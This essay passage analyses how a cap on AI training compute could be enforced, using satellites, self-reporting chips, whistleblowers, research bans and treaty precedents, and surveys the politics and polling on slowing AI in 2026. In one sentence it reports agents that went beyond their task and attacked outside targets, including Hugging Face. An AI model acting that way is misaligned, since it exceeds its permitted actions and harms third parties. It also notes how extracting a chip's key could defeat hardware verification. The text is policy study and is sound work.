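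Satellites and power meters are therefore useful for enforcing Aguirre's cap, which 10,000 H100s would take over three years to reach. But the same cluster would reach MIRI's cap in 28 hours, so governments would have to enforce that cap mainly through sales records, informants and intelligence agencies. In a talk about the draft treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledges that small data centres may be hard to find and hopes that most owners will obey a law requiring them to declare their chips.

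### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places, signing each answer with a secret key stored in its hardware. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within that time can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Owners would reveal only the chip's approximate location and wouldn't have to let anyone into the building.

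But anyone who extracted the key could make another device respond in the chip's place, and the chip's owner might be a government with excellent engineers and years to try. Some chips already have security features that could help, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot to test models confidentially, but Baker and colleagues expect the current features to be hackable.

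Scher and Thiergart estimate that designing more secure chips and waiting for them to replace most of the old ones would take two to five years. Adding a separate secure processor to existing chips, inside a case that shows or resists tampering, might take one to three years. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for monitoring declared chips as unfinished.

These features would burden the owners of AI chips, especially if a regulator could also use them to switch the chips off. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown. The features would threaten privacy far more if governments required them in every phone and laptop, but a limit on specialised AI chips does not need this.

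### Whistleblowers

Large AI projects need many people. OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, and Google's list for Gemini has 1,254. If each of 300 employees independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 95 percent. With 20 employees, the chance would fall to 18 percent.

Governments could set up a whistleblower programme quickly, without new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reports, financial rewards and regular meetings between staff and inspectors, which would make it harder for an employer or government to silence people. Employees could also see some of what their employer had told the inspectors, so they could spot lies. Inspectors could interview employees too, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for this because governments might abuse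 them.

Whistleblowers can reveal a hidden data centre or secret research that no satellite would detect. They are less likely to expose a small, carefully chosen team, and as AI takes over more of the work, secret projects will need fewer people. Reporting is also dangerous under a dictatorship.

### When the cap has to fall

Better algorithms make all these methods less effective over time. If developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability, a cap of 10²⁴ operations has to fall 243-fold in five years to keep them from reaching that ability. The table shows how the cap would fall and how much hardware a violator would need to reach the cap in 100 days. The costs assume MIRI's 2025 figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s.

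| Years from now | Cap needed | H100s to reach it in 100 days | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 116 | $3.6 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 39 | $1.2 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 13 | $400,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 | $130,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.5 | $15,000 |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.05 | $1,700 |

After two years, a cheat would need fewer than the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft allows outside declared data centres. Many ordinary businesses and university departments could afford that many. After five years, a single H100 could finish the training run in 48 days. After about six and a half years, a good gaming computer could finish it in 100 days, assuming it is a tenth as fast as an H100. It may take longer than that before home computers can do this because they have less memory than AI chips, but they are also likely to get faster unless the treaty prevents it.

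The dates depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody has measured well. The cap would reach gaming computers in about 13 years if the treaty slowed progress to 1.7-fold a year, but in three years if progress were tenfold a year.

These estimates also depend on where the danger begins. Models above MIRI's cap already exist and have not destroyed humanity, so the cap may be lower than it needs to be. If the danger begins at 10²⁷ operations, threefold progress each year would take over six years longer, or nearly 13 years in all, to bring dangerous training within reach of a home computer. A treaty that lasted for decades would still face this problem eventually.

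Governments could then let the limit lapse, monitor home computers or try to stop algorithms from improving. Baker and colleagues doubt that a limit set at a fixed level of compute or ability can last indefinitely. They would use inspections to watch the most advanced systems, so that society could prepare its defences before everyone had similar systems. This makes sense for cyberattacks, because people can repair weaknesses in advance, but it would be much less reassuring if home computers could create a superintelligence that nobody knew how to control. Scher and colleagues consider it wrong to monitor home computers and would restrict research instead.

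### Watching researchers

A research ban requires inspectors to watch people, because a new algorithm may leave no physical trace until somebody uses it. Scher estimates that the leading AI companies employ one or two thousand technical staff, and that the total might be around 100,000 with hardware companies and others included. Inspectors could track where these people work, interview them and work inside companies, as two federal inspectors do at each American nuclear power plant. He also suggests borrowing the methods governments use to stop intelligence officers from defecting. These measures would put researchers under serious surveillance.

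Scientific publishing would suffer too. Under American nuclear law, some information is "born secret", meaning it is classified as soon as anyone thinks of it, even someone outside the government. Scher notes that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the case ended before a higher court could rule. A similar law for AI would be harder to apply, since far more people can test a new algorithm than can build a bomb.

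Restricting research would nevertheless protect most other people's privacy if it worked. The cap would fall more slowly, so enforcement would not have to reach small businesses and homes as soon. The choice is between watching perhaps 100,000 specialists soon and watching many millions of computer owners later. But Scher admits he does not know whether inspectors could verify a research ban. If they couldn't, researchers would lose some freedom and the cap would keep falling anyway.

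Starting the limit late would make surveillance more intrusive. Once AI systems can do AI research, inspectors will have to check whether anyone is using them for it. That might require examining the work people give to AI systems, which could include very private material.

Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse centralised chips and records of researchers, but they argue that an uncontrolled race is more dangerous because it might leave between one and ten people in command of a superintelligence. That may be true, but the inspectors would be no less dangerous. Limiting their legal powers and requiring several countries to agree would help, although Caplan's worry that an international agency might gradually gain power also applies here.

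### What earlier treaties achieved

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most encouraging precedent. It is meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and in return it allows them to use nuclear power. States have considered or begun between 31 and 38 weapons programmes and given up most of them. Inspectors visit nuclear facilities in dozens of countries without searching people's homes, but they have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so inspections alone have not been enough.

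Nuclear technology is much less widespread than computing. Reactors produce valuable electricity, but households don't own them, and there is no commercial market for bombs. The nuclear treaty also benefits from the difficulty of making bomb fuel, which Berglas used as his model for controlling chips. But the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls by two-thirds each year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not.

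The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the secret Soviet programme that continued after it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but little direct evidence until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected in 1989. The calculation for whistleblowers above implies that somebody should have talked much sooner, but it assumes that people decide independently, and a police state can frighten all of them at once. A treaty that includes the United States and China would therefore need other ways to catch violations besides whistleblowers.

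Biological weapons were not a profitable product, but the biology behind them is useful in medicine and has spread widely. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore bans the weapons and leaves ordinary biology alone. A cap on AI training similarly tries to spare ordinary computing, but inspectors would find it harder to tell a dangerous AI from a useful one than to tell a biological weapon from ordinary biology.

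The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer, even though they were profitable and millions of households had them in refrigerators and spray cans. Scher estimates the CFC market at about $10 billion and contrasts it with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference, because the first figure is presumably a year's sales and the second is the price of a whole company. Nvidia's sales in the financial year before his talk were about $130 billion, or 13 times his figure for CFCs.

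A bigger difference is that manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, so people kept their refrigerators, while computing power has no comparable substitute. CFCs also escape into the air, where anyone can measure them. In 2018 scientists discovered from air samples that somebody was producing a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. A secret training run leaves no such evidence. Still, the protocol shows that governments can control a common product through the companies that make it, without inspecting the people who use it.

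Countries have also abandoned many technologies without an effective treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them had failed. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. People easily forget such cases because nothing is left to remind them, so they may underestimate how often restraint succeeds. Estimating the success rate, however, would also require counting the failures.

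Cost, technical doubts and political infighting explain some of these decisions at least as well as fear does. Restraint was also easier when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products in the meantime, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies can sell each improved model while they work on the next, and many companies in several countries are competing. A ban on superintelligence would still be more like the decisions to abandon those weapons than a limit on all computing would be, because billions of people already use computers and nobody yet depends on superintelligence.

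## Are calls for control already widespread?

Societies restrain a technology more readily when the public dislikes it, so it matters how many people already want to hold AI back. In 2020, two people who both took the danger seriously gave nearly opposite accounts of this. In *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* and the discussion below it, Barten called postponement a neglected cause. He thought people working on AI safety avoided it because they disliked regulation, and everyone else ignored it because they didn't know about the risk. The veteran of the 1990s debates remembered the outside world as so keen on regulation that a new article or book demanding it seemed to appear every 15 minutes.

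The veteran had spent those years around the Foresight Institute, where about half the people worried most about AI and the other half about nanotechnology. They saw the two as linked because they expected an advanced AI to invent nanotechnology, and nanotechnology to supply enough computing power to build an AI by brute force. The veteran could therefore count people who wanted to restrict nanotechnology as allies of people who wanted to restrict AI. Barten hadn't known that anyone had connected the two.

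The two also moved in different circles. If one in 20 of Barten's acquaintances favoured postponement, he would have about a one in five chance of finding no ally among 30 of them, whatever the general public thought. Barten had posted on LessWrong, a forum whose members tend to like technology and dislike regulation. The veteran suspected something like this and advised him to look among environmentalists instead.

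### McKibben and the ETC Group

The veteran's best example was Bill McKibben, whose book *Enough* (2003) is mainly about altering the genes of future children, with shorter attacks on advanced robots and nanotechnology. McKibben accepts gene therapy for the sick. But he argues that people in rich countries already live well enough, and that a girl whose parents had bought her a talent for running could never know whether her victories were her own. He would object to such technologies even if they worked perfectly. Someone who wants to build AGI once it is safe can therefore join him in asking for a halt, but would disagree with him about what should happen afterwards.

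Barten followed up the suggestion by reading McKibben's later book *Falter* (2019). He found that McKibben recognised the danger from AGI and did not count on a technical fix, and said he knew of nobody else who did both. But McKibben relied for his information about AGI on people such as Bostrom, whom Barten did not regard as wanting to postpone it. Barten reasoned that McKibben would have cited a school of thought in favour of postponing AGI if one existed.

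The ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that studies how new technologies affect the poor, did campaign for a moratorium. In its 2003 report *The Big Down*, it asked governments to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials immediately, because hardly anyone had tested how such tiny particles affect human health. Governments did not agree to a general moratorium, but the campaign probably helped to put the safety of nanoparticles on the agenda. In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended more testing and some precautions in 2004.

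Neither McKibben nor the ETC Group was trying to slow down computers. In the early 2000s, many people wanted to restrict something that might one day contribute to dangerous AI, and these were the people the veteran was counting. Barten was looking for people who wanted to restrict AI because it might cause human extinction, and there were very few of them.

### From near-taboo to open letters

Grace described a similar gap in December 2022. Most of the people she knew who feared extinction from AI had dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down, and she agreed with another writer that the subject had been almost taboo. She added that she could see only a small part of a large community.

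Some of the motives Grace noticed had little to do with whether a slowdown would work. People who were grateful for what technology had already done found it painful to side with Luddites. Others hoped to live in the utopia that AI might bring, or didn't want a conflict with people whose projects they would be obstructing. She also suspected that people tended to treat any limit as worthless unless it stopped every dangerous project for good. Her list of about ten ways to slow AI included regulating the production and trade of chips to reduce the supply of compute.

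In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop voluntarily. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed the letter, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The institute's statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on superintelligence with no fixed end. Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was published in July 2026.

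### The politics of 2026

By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were making similar demands. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote it partly in response to an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents went beyond their task and attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

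Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked growth in ability, and governments would seek a wider agreement, particularly with China. He favored checkpoints rather than a halt or an open-ended pause. A model that reached a certain level of ability could go no further until its developer produced evidence that it was safe.

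Two days later Donald Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said that the United States needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). His allies thought the executives were exaggerating or serving their own interests. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that a divided Congress was unlikely to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident. At the end of September Trump and the companies agreed on voluntary standards, which included independent audits.

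Campaigners wanted much more than this. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning. World leaders also called for restraint at the United Nations that month. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their support for pacing and coordination but thought the situation was too urgent for anything but practical solutions.

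The executives raised the subject again on 30 November. Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train later ones, in case AI began to improve itself faster than people could follow. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already postponed the most expensive stage of training its next model from November to January, while continuing smaller experiments.

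In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as people became more capable and safety measures more trustworthy. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI suggested setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Developers can track perplexity during training, which would help with the difficulty that made Scher and colleagues settle for limiting compute. But a model's perplexity depends on the text it has to predict and doesn't show whether the model will try to deceive anyone, so regulators would need other tests too.

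Some politicians found these proposals too mild. In the same month Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The Democrats had just won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which made safety legislation more likely. By December 2026, then, advocates like Barten had allies. But Trump still favoured voluntary safeguards, and neither the United States nor China had agreed to slow AI by law.

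### What the public thinks

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026. Asked to choose among three descriptions of the pace of AI development, 64 percent chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". The sampling error for the 64 percent figure is about two points in either direction.

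About eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important that the government keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China, which is Trump's main reason for refusing a slowdown. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) points out that these answers do not establish which regulations people would support.

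Other surveys suggest that most people want something short of a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey of more than 2,500 people the next month found that 57 percent thought AI was bad for society and 42 percent thought it was good. But 50 percent thought it was good for them personally, and 49 percent thought it was bad.

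The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73 percent of people in the same survey saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, and 65 percent a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. That is a large share for such an extreme outcome, but it means that much of the support for restraint comes from people with other worries. A treaty that stopped superintelligence but let companies replace truck drivers with today's models would do little to protect those drivers' jobs. The headline figures may therefore overstate support for campaigns against superintelligence.

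About two-thirds of those surveyed opposed building new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed having them in their own area. Opponents included 76 percent of Democrats and roughly half of Republicans, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. Data centres became an issue in close contests in Ohio and Michigan, and some Republican candidates distanced themselves from Trump's support for them.

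All of these surveys covered only Americans and were conducted within weeks of alarming news. They did not measure opinion in China, which would have to agree to a worldwide limit.

### What people want to limit

The calls look much less like a single movement when sorted by what they would restrict.

| Target | Who has called for limits | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | The 2023 and 2025 open letters, Amodei, Altman, Ansari | From company standards to a legal ban |
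| Data centres | Many American voters and some candidates | Fewer new sites |
| Chips | Supporters of inference-only chips; MIRI, which would also restrict models and research | Law or treaty |
| Computing progress itself | Berglas, who later gave up the idea; Burns, on energy grounds | Moratorium or cap on chip design |

Most of the prominent calls for control are about AI models and would leave chipmakers free to build faster processors for every other purpose. Amodei and Altman also want to keep building better AI.

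Opponents of data centres are closer to limiting computing, though often without meaning to. Someone who objects to the noise or higher electricity bills may have no opinion about superintelligence. If a town turns down a data centre, the company can build it in another town, and if the whole country does, the company can go abroad. This kind of opposition slows AI only if suitable sites become scarce everywhere.

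Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten American export rules, including one that would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad. The bills are meant to control who gets chips, and they would not slow chip technology in the United States.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere put forward the most developed new proposal for chips. They suggested pausing the training of frontier models for about ten years, as two of them explained to Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These chips run existing models efficiently but restrict some of the operations that training needs, so even a large number of them would be of little practical use for training. Manufacturers could also set the chips to run only approved models.

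With this plan, the public would lose much less than under a halt, because people could keep using the AI they already have. But as with any limit on production, governments would also have to control the chips already in data centres. The plan would not stop computing progress either. Engineers could keep making inference cheaper, so a company could run many more copies of an approved model or run each copy for longer on each task.

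*Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips* (Burns, 2024) is one of the few calls to limit computing progress itself, though for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Chipmakers pack transistors ever more tightly, which concentrates heat, so computers need elaborate cooling. Burns proposes limiting how densely transistors are packed and adopting a principle of "computational sufficiency", under which society would use only as much computing as it needs. Burns hopes this would reduce energy use and costs and make room for new manufacturers.

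But denser chips have also become much more efficient. Burns reports that between 2008 and 2023, the number of calculations a computer could do per unit of electricity doubled every 2.29 years. At that rate, efficiency would grow about 20-fold in ten years. A cap that ended those gains would save electricity only if people did far fewer calculations than they otherwise would, or if engineers found other ways to make chips efficient. Burns thinks engineers might find other ways, because the industry has treated efficiency as a by-product of making chips denser and neglected alternatives such as slower chips.

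Environmentalists and people who fear AI could both support such a cap, but they would soon disagree about the details. Burns wants more companies to make chips, but Branwen's case for controlling fabs depends on there being few of them, because a hundred manufacturers would be much harder to inspect than five. A cap on density would also let anyone build a more powerful computer by using more chips, so it couldn't hold AI back for long without a limit on the number of chips.

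### Does another advocate add anything?

Many people want to restrict AI, but hardly anyone wants to restrict computing progress as a whole, and the argument from redundancy conflates the two. An advocate of worldwide limits on chip technology is not repeating Amodei and Altman. That so few people support such limits may only mean that the idea is a bad one. Berglas was its clearest supporter and came to think it unworkable, so a new advocate should be able to answer the objections that persuaded others.

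More support can still be useful even where support is already wide. Suppose a bill needs the votes of 60 out of 100 senators, and each senator independently has the same chance of supporting it. If each senator's chance rises from 40 to 45 percent, the bill's chance of passing rises from almost zero to about 0.2 percent. If it rises from 55 to 60 percent, the bill's chance rises from 18 to 54 percent. If it rises from 75 to 80 percent, the bill's chance hardly changes, because it was already almost certain to pass. Senators mostly vote with their parties, so the real changes would be less smooth, but the example shows that extra support is worth most when a proposal already has a lot of support but has not yet won.

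After the midterms, an American law on checkpoints might have been in that middle range, but a worldwide limit on computing was nowhere near it. One more advocate for such a limit would probably achieve little in the short run because too few people supported it, which is the opposite of what the argument from redundancy claims.

Advocacy can also matter without a vote. Grace thought that if people came to disapprove of dangerous AI, their disapproval would affect which jobs researchers took, what companies allowed and eventually the law. An engineer can turn down a job for this reason without waiting for others to do the same.

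In the discussion of *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, one participant raised another version of the argument. They thought nobody could get a treaty without first persuading AI researchers that it was necessary, and wondered whether a treaty would still be needed after that. The events of 2026 suggest that it would, because people who agree that everyone should slow down may still be afraid to do it alone. Amodei and Altman were already persuaded, yet Amodei still asked for a law. He noted that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a six-week delay a serious disadvantage. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

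Advocacy's contribution to the change in opinion is harder to determine. Amodei's essay and the surveys came after the 2023 and 2025 letters, but also after the attack on Hugging Face and a great improvement in AI. If events like these caused most of the change, further campaigning might add little until the next incident, though advocates could use the time to work out what governments should do when one occurs. Public opinion was also not the only obstacle, since the American government had not adopted a binding slowdown even though 64 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast.

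A call for stricter limits might increase support for milder ones by making them look reasonable, or reduce it by making everyone who is worried about AI look extreme. The social scientists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022, in online experiments about the animal rights and climate movements. A radical group increased support for a moderate one in the same movement when it used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when only its aims were radical. That gives little reason to expect that a peaceful campaign to stop chip progress would increase support for Amodei's checkpoints, though AI may differ from the movements they studied.

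Advocacy also takes people's time. Barten thought an hour spent on postponement probably did more good than an hour spent on safety research, except for talented safety researchers. He argued that most people can't do that research but could help by warning others. A critic replied that people who can't contribute to technical work aren't necessarily good at changing policy.

During a final check of *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) found a series of older posts that said many of the same things, but published the essay anyway because the idea had still not entered general discussion. That reason was sensible in May 2025 but weaker by the end of 2026, when the idea that AI should slow down was common in newspapers.

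There was far less work on how to maintain a slowdown in more than one country. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought such a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. An engineer who found a reliable way to check what a data centre's chips are doing, or a diplomat who could interest the Chinese government in using it, would contribute much more than another person signing an American letter.
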